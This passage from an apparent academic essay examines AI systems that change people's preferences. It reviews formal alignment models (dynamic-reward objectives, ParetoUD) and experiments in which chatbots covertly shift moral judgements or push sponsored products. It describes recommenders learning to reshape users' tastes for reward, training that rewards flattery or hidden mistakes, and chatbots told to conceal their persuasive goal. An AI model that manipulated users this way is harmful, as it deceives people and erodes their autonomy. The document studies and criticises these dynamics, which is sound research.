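Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, in a 2022 article on automated influence, also deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, and describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission. Permission explains why Ben's training and Colburn's hired expert seem harmless. But the definition seems too broad, since people often argue with each other without asking first, and a friend who sets out to make you like jazz by playing you good records isn't manipulating you. Earlier influence can also lead a person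 to give permission, and Ashton and Franklin note that a system could first try to change which preferences a person wants to have.

### Cara and Dev

Cara's change of mind passes all these tests. She was aware that the chatbot's figures were changing her view and did not resist. The figures influenced her through her ability to assess evidence, nobody hid anything from her, and a voter ought to consider the cost of a bus line.

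Suppose Dev's assistant mentioned taxis late on working days for a month, because that was when he was most likely to say yes. Whether he would have resisted depends on how much of the process we imagine him seeing. If he had paid attention to one suggestion one evening, he would not have minded. If he had seen a chart of the whole month, with his tiredness, the suggestions and the maker's income from each ride, he would probably have switched the assistant off. The chart seems the fairer test, because his preference changed over the whole month. Christman's later test would also give Dev the chart, since it requires an adequate description of the process. But it depends on how the present Dev reacts, and he likes taxis and may not care. It also concerns basic values and commitments, and a taste for taxis is hardly one. The 1991 version therefore works better for Dev, as it does for Beth.

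Mele's conditions do not exclude Dev's preference. Even if the timing bypassed his judgement, he could probably go back to the bus within a week, so he is not compelled in Mele's original sense. The newer explanation of Sally's case does not fit him either, because nothing in his old character ruled out taxis. Mele was trying to explain what is wrong when people act on values completely unlike their own. His conditions would apply to an assistant that turned Dev against his family, but might not apply to one that gave him many small nudges towards a product.

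The council can't question Dev as he was a year ago, but it could ask the maker for the record of what the assistant suggested and when, and show it to him. If he looks at it, thinks again and still prefers taxis, he has at least reviewed his preference in the way that Weimer requires. If he can't bring himself to consider it, there is more reason to doubt the preference, though he keeps his vote either way.

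It is harder to say whether anyone manipulated Dev. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could say yes, because the influence was hidden. If the maker had labelled every suggestion "sponsored", Dev might still have agreed when he was tired, and Benn and Lazar's view would leave room to call that manipulation too. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on somebody's aim. A manager who chose late evenings because tired people think less carefully was manipulating Dev. But the manager may only have asked for more rides, and the program may have found the timing by trial and error, without anyone intending Dev to reason badly or even knowing that he was tired. Christman's question about resistance does not depend on finding a manipulator, because Dev would have had the same reason to switch off the assistant whether a person or a program had worked out when to ask him.

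## Formal models of AI systems that change preferences

If Dev's assistant learned by trial and error when to suggest taxis, it could have learned to change his tastes in the same way. Its maker rewards it for taxi rides. If Dev books more rides once he likes taxis, suggestions that make him like taxis will earn more reward, and the assistant will learn to give them.

A program with a more generous goal, such as giving people what they prefer, can have the same incentive. It can earn its reward by supplying what people want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument in 2019. As Ashton and Franklin recount, he pointed out that a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or song, can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

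Suppose a video service shows a viewer either content N or content V each week for two weeks. By her present tastes, N is worth 6 a week and V is worth 2. N does not change her tastes, but a week of V changes them so that V is worth 12 a week to her. Two weeks of N are worth 12 whether we use her tastes at the start, at the time or at the end, since they stay the same. Two weeks of V are worth 4 by her original tastes (2 + 2), 14 by the tastes she has during each week (2 + 12), and 24 by her final tastes (12 + 12).

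A program that adds up her satisfaction as it occurs will show her V, and so will one that learns from her verdict at the end. V might be a stream of gambling videos that bores her for a week and that she then finds hard to stop watching. It might also be a good music course, where she spends a dull week learning to follow a fugue and then enjoys fugues more than she ever enjoyed pop songs. Both fit the same numbers, so nobody could tell from the numbers whether the change in her was legitimate.

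### Comparing with a world without the system

Ashton and Franklin summarise three attempts, from 2021 and 2022, to remove the incentive to change preferences by asking how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) showed that a recommender has no incentive to change a user's preferences if it chooses content to suit the preferences she would have had without it, because nothing it shows her can alter those. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) penalised a recommender for shifting preferences "unnaturally", and defined natural shifts as those that would occur if the user saw randomly selected content. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2022) looked for the causal path through which changing preferences could raise a program's reward, and stopped the program from using that path as a means, though it might still change people's tastes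 as a side effect.

With this approach, the designer does not have to decide which tastes are good. If the viewer would have kept watching N by herself, Everitt's recommender shows her N. But the comparison assumes that someone can estimate what she would have come to like, and that the system has a way to do nothing. A video service has to show something, and even a year of random videos would change a viewer's tastes.

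It also treats whatever would have happened anyway as the proper standard, although that includes advertising, the influence of friends and the options a person happens to have. Ana lost interest in the bus without any AI system, so by this standard her change was natural. It also counts Eva's preference as natural, and a program that helped her imagine using the bus as interference.

The baseline also fails to separate Cara from Dev. Cara would have kept wanting the bus without the chatbot, so its accurate figures changed her preference just as the assistant's suggestions changed Dev's. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and that causal analysis can't distinguish the welcome changes from the unwelcome ones. Someone who signs up for a music course wants her tastes to develop differently than they would have without it.

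### A reward function that changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in a more general form. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with people's preferences or values. Researchers often describe the system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the system's possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a number. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. The reward function never changes, which in effect assumes that the preferences it represents never change either.

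In Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a person is in one of several cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and the program's actions can move her between them. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it would be better to model a change of belief like Cara's separately, but note that existing methods of learning what people want don't separate beliefs, moods and preferences. They keep the comparison with inaction and use it to define influence. A policy influences someone if her reward functions develop differently from how they would if the program always did nothing. This influence may be good or bad for her.

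Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man whom a program can expose to conspiracy theories. At first, he rates each exposure −100 and each round of being left alone 10. Once he believes the theories, he rates each exposure 100 and each round of being left alone −100. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. If the program adds up the ratings he gives at the time of each round, three rounds of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and three rounds of leaving him alone total 30.

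Carroll and colleagues then change the story to one about a tired woman who is on the sofa, scrolling through her phone, and doesn't want a program to nudge her to work out. After working out, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. She has the same numbers as the man and the same rules for how she changes, yet many people would want the program to act in her case and leave him alone. If those people are right, no general rule that uses only the mathematical description can give the correct answer in both cases.

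One could object that a fuller description of what the man and the woman care about would distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues allow for this, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice. Another suggestion is to treat tastes as part of the state of the world, like the weather, and to keep a single reward function that takes them into account. They reply that this either means judging each moment by the tastes of that moment, which favours converting the man, or leaves open whose tastes to judge by. They also prove that once a designer has decided how to score a whole course of events, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process again, so the difficulty is in choosing how to score it.

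### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to the viewer, assuming she would have kept watching N if the service had done nothing.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Choice for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week by her tastes that week | V, by 14 to 12 |
| Final reward | Every week by the tastes she ends up with | V, by 24 to 12 |
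| Initial reward | Every week by the tastes she started with | N, by 12 to 4 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each week by the tastes she would have had without the program | N, by 12 to 4 |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only among plans that leave her tastes to develop as they would have | N, since V changes her tastes |
| Myopic reward | The present week only, by her present tastes | N, by 6 to 2 |
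| Privileged reward | Every week by one set of tastes that the designer picks | N or V, depending on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every set of tastes she could come to have, each compared with inaction | N, since V does worse by her original tastes |

A recommender that learns from people's clicks over a long period roughly maximises real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about simple cases with two reward functions, where a person who moves to the second cannot return to the first. If the second yields a higher average reward in the long run, a program with a long enough planning horizon will do best by changing the person. Even a small advantage is enough. If the viewer's new tastes made V worth only 7, two weeks of V would score 9, less than two weeks of N, but six weeks of V would score 37 against 36 for N. The objective also adds a score of 2 under her old tastes to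 a score of 12 under her new ones, and that total means little if she has also changed how she uses the scale, as people in surveys do.

Final reward gives a program even more freedom, because the person's judgement before the change doesn't count. A single week of V would be enough, since the viewer would afterwards value it at 12, against 6 for a week of N. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots. People compare finished responses, and the program learns to produce the sort they choose. This training may reward a response that flatters the judge or hides a mistake. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify real systems to match them to the eight objectives.

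Initial reward can look safe because changing the viewer's tastes can't change the standard, but it also holds people to whatever they wanted at the start. If a man begins therapy with a chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that serves his initial wishes may encourage them. Learning his wishes again later may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is. The objective also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A program can motivate him to become one, but he then hates it. The program should still keep him writing poetry permanently if it is judged by his initial ambition.

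Under natural shifts reward, the standard can change, but only as it would have without the program. A tutor therefore gets no credit for an interest the pupil would never have found otherwise. It also gives the wrong result for the poet, whose ambition would have lasted. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from how preferences would have developed naturally, which rules out both the gambling videos and the music course. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only option left is to do nothing.

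Myopic reward removes the incentive for schemes that bring reward later, but it also makes a program ignore later harm. Misleading headlines get clicks today but erode readers' trust, so a myopic program would keep writing them. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but the model doesn't help the designer choose them. The designer could, for example, use Arneson's idea of what a person would want after calm and informed deliberation.

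Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. To qualify, a policy must do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then chooses a qualifying policy that no other can beat by some of these reward functions without doing worse by others. The rule never adds up rewards from different reward functions, and it permits influence that every version of the person would accept.

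The rule's weakness is that it is too cautious. In the examples of the conspiracy theories and the tired woman, it permits only inaction. It also gives a veto to every version of a person that the program could produce. For example, a program that could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist may recommend a good science documentary to him only if that conspiracy theorist would not object. Giving a program more power to change people could therefore reduce the number of helpful things it may do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers might reconsider whether to build a system at all if inaction is the only policy that passes.

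The examples are small, contain no data about real people, and assume that the designer knows every reward function. They therefore show that each objective can fail or become useless, but not how often this would happen in practice.

### Asking people about the change

The music student and the man who falls for conspiracy theories may differ in what they think about the change in their preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe second-order preferences, which they call meta-preferences, and preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. A woman may be glad to end up liking opera and still object if a hypnotist caused it. Franklin and colleagues think there is strong reason to prefer processes that are not manipulative, serve one's interests and help one towards one's goals.

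Suppose the viewer dislikes anyone changing her tastes without her knowledge, and would subtract 5 from any plan that did so, but has no objection to a course she has signed up for. Two weeks of gambling videos then score 14 − 5 = 9, less than the 12 for N, while the music course still scores 14. The dynamic-reward model cannot directly include that 5, because its reward functions evaluate actions and events, not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting reward functions evaluate such changes could help to capture legitimacy and autonomy.

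But the 5 comes from the viewer before she changed. Afterwards she may be grateful, as Beth was to the dean, and see no reason to subtract anything. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are at least more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. They admit that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences as well.

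One practical suggestion is for the recommender to ask users first. If it could predict how a video would affect a user's preferences, it could ask whether she was comfortable with that, much as film classifications warn people about content that might upset them. It could also show her what it had inferred about her, so that if she had watched several musicals from the 1970s, she could explain that they were not really her taste.

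Consent works for a music course, since the student signs up in order to change. It works less well for Dev's assistant, because Dev might have objected only to the month of suggestions as a whole, rather than to any single one. The system would have to ask him about the whole month in advance, and its maker may not know what a month of trial and error will produce.

Franklin and colleagues also use meta-preferences to question accounts of idealised preferences like Arneson's, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. A person can therefore have her own preferences about whether to trust her calm self or her passionate one. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so the viewer's 5 would not always be decisive.

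Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) addresses the larger question. If people's values are malleable, a designer who wants to align a system with them needs to know which changes to those values are legitimate. The designer can fail by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues cite Ammann when they explain the appeal of avoiding influence altogether, and they intend ParetoUD to avoid the need to say exactly which influences are legitimate.

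### Roles instead of preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. Preferences change and depend on context, so in their view they can't guide a system that does many different things for a person. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

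This gives a simple account of the music course. Changing what pupils can enjoy is part of a teacher's job, but not the job of a service that offers an evening's entertainment. It also fits Dev's case. If a human assistant took commission from a taxi firm and brought up taxis whenever his employer was tired, we would call him a bad assistant without first having to decide whether the employer's earlier or later opinion of taxis should count.

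However, the roles themselves can be objectionable. Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife met the standards of her role, but those standards were wrong. Tan and colleagues' requirement of agreement gives some protection against this, but the people who negotiate will have adapted to their own circumstances, and the taxi firm will presumably want to take part. Teachers also have a long tradition from which to learn roughly what good teaching is, whereas people are still working out what to expect of an AI assistant. Tan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it.

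### Limits on where preferences go

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since used them in different ways. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Carroll and colleagues when he describes "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions influence the values by which people will judge it. He takes this as one reason to think that alignment has no unique, fixed target. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw a more practical conclusion from the same fact. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, think that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and treat alignment as a problem of controlling how a person's preferences change over time.

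Their model represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, which have layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to values. It also separates the program's actions from the setting its designers give it, such as how it frames options. In Dev's case, this would help distinguish what the program learned by trial and error from what the manager decided.

Within this model, the program tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five limits:

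- Conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below some tolerance.
- Looking back from the preferences she ends up with, she must not regret the course of events too much.
- Her preferences must not move too far from where a baseline policy would have left them.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not, on average, increase.
- When the program is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

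The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because Beth regrets nothing. The limit on conflict would not protect the Deferential Wife, whose wants do not conflict. The limit on factual error does better with Cara and Dev. Cara's chatbot made her beliefs about the cost more accurate, while an assistant that selected only the true facts in favour of taxis could leave Dev with a worse idea of how taxis and buses compare. But this limit could miss suggestions that worked because Dev was tired, since they might not change his beliefs at all.

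Much therefore depends on the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between a person's expected preferences under the program and under the baseline, and cap both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose Dev's liking for taxis would have stayed at 3 out of 10, and the assistant raises it by 0.2 a week. After ten weeks the gap is 2, and the gaps add up to 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11. If the cap on the sum were 10, the assistant would have to stop before the tenth week, although Dev might not have noticed the change in any single week.

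Oddly, the rule is strictest on lasting changes. A course that permanently raised a pupil's liking for fugues by one point would use up the same budget in ten weeks, while a passing craze would use little of it. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap at each step as a limit on speed, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, which could open all at once. Because they compare averages, a program that was equally likely to make someone love or hate a thing might register no gap. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, since it compares the probabilities of all the ways the person's reward functions could develop.

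Somebody also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's present course reflects discrimination, addiction or violence, which may be Eva's situation. They present their five limits as one possible set and leave the tolerances open. They call the limits meta-preferences, but a designer imposes them, whereas Franklin and colleagues used that term for preferences that people have about themselves. The limits could stop the program from helping a viewer who wanted a thorough change in her tastes.

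Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, apply this concern to whole populations. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that models her values as a running average of what she has valued so far. The assistant pulls her towards that average, while her friends and her experience of a changing world pull her in other directions. In the simplest case, with one person and a world that changes steadily, they derive that her values lag behind by 1 + α/λ times as much as they would without the assistant's pull, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model of her. With their standard settings, in which both are 0.1, the lag doubles. Raising α to 0.5 makes it six times as large as it would be without the pull.

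A program can therefore hold people to their old values even while it keeps learning about them, if it learns slowly and influences them strongly. This result depends on large assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues suppose that each state of the world has a best set of values, and they measure the lag as the distance from that set, though they say they are making no ethical claim. Their assistant also only reflects a person's past back to her, so it can slow a change but could not have given Dev a liking for taxis that he never had.

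To apply any limit on how much the assistant influences Dev, its maker would need to know what he wanted each week and estimate what he would have wanted without it. Kanwal and Tran expect the system to infer people's preferences and beliefs from their behaviour, feedback and language. If the maker relied on the assistant for this, the program that influenced Dev would also estimate how much it had influenced him.

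## Measuring AI influence on what people value

Researchers can study by experiment how far an assistant changes its users, even if its maker doesn't know. They can ask people what they think, let some of them talk to a chatbot, and then ask everyone again. If the people who talked to the chatbot change their answers more than the others do, the chatbot probably had an effect. The experiment would not show whether the new answers are any less the users' own. It would detect a change in both Cara and Dev but give no reason to treat them differently.

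Even the change is hard to measure, because people often give different answers to the same question when nobody has tried to persuade them.

### How often people change their answers anyway

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 of these choices in each session, with a few days between sessions. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that people would not recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed attention checks.

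Even with no chatbot trying to influence them, these people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less so when the features conflicted.

Two answers from the same person will differ more often than these percentages suggest. If someone departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time, at random, two of her answers to the same question will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Researchers who questioned her before and after a conversation with a chatbot would have almost a one in three chance of seeing a change that the chatbot did not cause.

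Some of the changes followed a pattern. Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature in each session. Estimates from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many of the more consistent people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they really thought, or taking short cuts because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. But they conclude that researchers can't distinguish the two from records of choices alone, and also need to collect people's reasons.

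Even without AI influence, a measured change may not reflect what a person thinks. Nobody manipulated these participants, so a council that looked only for manipulation would have accepted all their answers, including the ones they gave because they were tired.

Researchers can't subtract 6 or 20 per cent from the results of other experiments, because choosing between two patients is different from rating something on a scale. Random changes also tend to cancel out in averages over many people, so they matter most when judging a single person.

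### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes his relative although she is bad at her job. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

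After each description, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating. In the other four, the control condition, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it once more 14 to 16 days later.

If a participant first rated the act above 5, the chatbot tried to make her more lenient, for example by mentioning the pressure the person was under. If she rated it below 5, the chatbot tried to make her stricter, for example by mentioning harm that the person could have foreseen. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing.

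Many participants had rated none of the acts below 5, so the comparison of all three conditions could include only 26 people. Their average immorality ratings were as follows.

| Condition | Before | Just after | After 14–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

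The immediate effect was d = 1.58 in the strict condition and 0.74 in the lenient condition. After two weeks, the effect was 1.04 in the lenient condition, while for the strict condition Teng and colleagues give 2.27 in their results and 2.07 in their abstract. These values are large, but ratings changed by about one and a quarter points towards strictness and less than half a point towards leniency. When Teng and colleagues included all 47 people who returned, the immediate drop in the lenient condition was half a point. The values of d are probably large partly because people who all start on the same side of the scale have similar ratings, which makes the standard deviation small.

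Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The values of d did grow, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversations, so the results support at most the claim that the effects lasted.

The chatbot also may not have caused all of the lasting change. Someone who would normally rate the manager's behaviour at 6 might give it an 8 on a day when her own boss has annoyed her. Her next rating will probably be closer to 6, whatever the chatbot does. Because the chatbot always tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, this shift would look like its effect. The steady average in the control condition doesn't rule this out, because that condition included both high and low first ratings, and a fall in the high ones could have offset a rise in the low ones.

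Teng and colleagues therefore divided the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly just after the conversation, so the immediate effect does seem to come from the chatbot. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell, but the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect lasted. But the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap between the two, so some of the leniency measured after two weeks would probably have appeared without any persuasion.

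Another problem is that the chatbot pushed both groups towards the middle of the scale. The control group talked about cats and dogs, not about the manager or the teacher. Five minutes of discussing an act with anybody might make a person's judgement of it less extreme. To separate the effects of steering and discussion, researchers would need a chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side, or one that tried to move some people from 7 to 9.

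Judgements about punishment changed much less consistently. Participants' ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction just after the conversations, but this overall effect was gone two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a different kind of judgement. Still, if the participants had come to care more about fairness at work, one might expect them to want worse consequences for the manager.

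### What the participants noticed

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, though they did not ask participants about this directly. They asked how much participants liked each chatbot and how convincing it was, and found no significant difference between the one that discussed morality and the one that discussed pets. But people can notice that a friend is arguing for the other side and still like him just as much. The chatbot was supposed to hide its aim, but it is unclear how many participants guessed it.

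Even if nobody did, the new judgements could be authentic. A participant might say that she had not thought about the pressure on the teacher, and that it makes his behaviour a little less bad. She can give that reason openly, as Cara can give the cost of the bus. But if she had started with a rating of 3, the same chatbot would have talked about the harm to the student instead. Its instructions were to make her rating "more justified and more reflective", which a good teacher might also want, but also to influence the rating subtly and in a direction that had nothing to do with the merits of the case.

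Colburn would want to know whether she would still explain her judgement in the same way after reading those instructions. Repeated ratings of immorality can't show this. Teng and colleagues measured how the ratings changed, and their evidence is better for the change just after the conversations than for the change two weeks later.

### Judging authenticity from transcripts

In contrast, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, began with a definition of inauthenticity. They studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The other two authors are at the University of Toronto, and one of them is also at the ACS Research Group.

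Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. By values they mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She may know all the facts and think the forest matters, but if an AI assistant pressures her, without her realising it, into accepting that economic needs should come first, her value judgement is inauthentic.

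Like the endorsement account, this definition tests a judgement against other things the person cares about. It has the same weakness, because Beth's long hours fit the values the dean's brainwashers gave her.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for inauthentic judgements. They compare this to a doctor who could easily mislead her patients because they depend on her knowledge, but who might never do so. In their terms, a conversation has the potential to distort value judgements when the user hands over moral judgements to the AI. This potential is mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion, moderate if the user regularly asks it things like "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if the user relies on it entirely for moral judgement.

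To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude rate the transcripts. A small version of Claude discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger version, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000 or so. In a separate test, the small version discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

To check Claude's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a rater who answered "mild" every time would miss by more than one level only when the correct answer was "severe". The check shows only that Claude agreed fairly well with one person about how much a user was relying on the AI, not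 that either of them could tell whether the user's judgements were authentic.

### What the ratings showed

Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements was less common, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. People use chatbots so much that even these rates would mean many such conversations a day.

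The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. The figure was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. These figures combine beliefs, value judgements and actions, so they are not rates of inauthentic values.

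In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked for the AI's verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong". They wanted to know whether they had behaved badly, or what sort of person their partner was. The AI often answered confidently, and users rarely disagreed. Dev, by contrast, never asked his assistant what he should think about buses. Asking for a verdict can also be authentic, as when someone consults a priest whose judgement she has good reason to trust. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself.

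They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as expressions of regret, and found none for value judgements in the main sample. They caution that this is weak evidence that no distortion occurred, since users may regret a judgement only later, or never, and regret could be detected only if users expressed it in the same conversation.

About 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270, showed signs that people had acted against their values. In about 50 instances, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, and then regretted it. Some said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These quotations come from AI-written summaries, so they are illustrative and may not be users' exact words.

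These cases come closest, in the three studies, to evidence of inauthenticity, because the people disowned what they had done. But their regret may have had other causes. Many of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and it is easier to disown a message that has gone badly. If a former partner had replied warmly, the sender might have thought the AI's words expressed her feelings exactly. The regret was also about messages, which people can disown without any change in their values.

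### The conversations people liked

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, as did those with similar potential to distort value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values.

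Even if approval on reflection makes a judgement one's own, these ratings are weak evidence of it, because a thumbs up involves little reflection and may only mean that the user enjoyed hearing that she was right. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The ratings do suggest that approval at the time is a poor way to detect distortion, which matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback because it relies on such approval. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one program that scores responses in this kind of training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the responses that worried them.

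### Telling people and asking again

A more direct approach is to tell people how an AI system influenced them and see whether they stand by the result. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61 per cent of its users chose one, compared with 22 per cent of those using the search page. Only 22 per cent of those the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

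Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Afterwards the researchers explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. In the three conditions where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the proportion keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not a significant change. Only about a third of participants had kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of those who kept it changed their minds.

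Salvi and colleagues think this shows the chatbot produced genuine conviction. But the alternative to the book was a dollar, not another book. A reader might well prefer the sponsored thriller to a dollar and still wish she had chosen the history book she came for. Letting people go back to the catalogue would have been a better test of whether the choice was theirs.

The 5 points also don't cleanly measure how many people disowned the chatbot's influence. In another condition, the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally. This had little effect on what people chose, yet the proportion keeping their book fell by 3.2 points after the explanation. Some people may have given up their book because they were annoyed to learn that the researchers had misled them.

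The chatbot's success in steering people was most strongly associated with raising doubts about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. Praising the sponsored books made no measurable difference, perhaps because the chatbot did so in nearly every conversation. Dev's assistant could likewise have played down the bus more than it praised taxis.

People can also be warned beforehand. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. Among people who received no warning, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), and nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. But when people first read the chatbot's instructions, including the one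 telling it to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

This experiment comes close to testing whether a person would have resisted if she had paid attention to how her view was forming, which is the question in Christman's 1991 account. On average, about half of the change depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was trying to do, but this doesn't show that half of the change was inauthentic. People who had read the instructions argued back more and thought the conversation more manipulative, so they may have dismissed good arguments along with bad ones. If someone had told Cara that her chatbot was trying to persuade her to vote no, she might have ignored its figures even though they were accurate.

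People's opinion of a persuader can change more than their opinion of the subject. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the experimenters told participants halfway through each session that the chatbot had been adapting to their physiological signals. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but later conversations moved their attitudes about as much as earlier ones had. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, the experimenters could not tell whether it lowered the ratings or whether participants were just tired of the chatbot.

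### Separating second thoughts from noise

None of these three experiments told participants how a chatbot had changed their moral judgements and then asked whether they still held the new ones. An experiment that did so would need to allow for the instability that Keswani and colleagues found.

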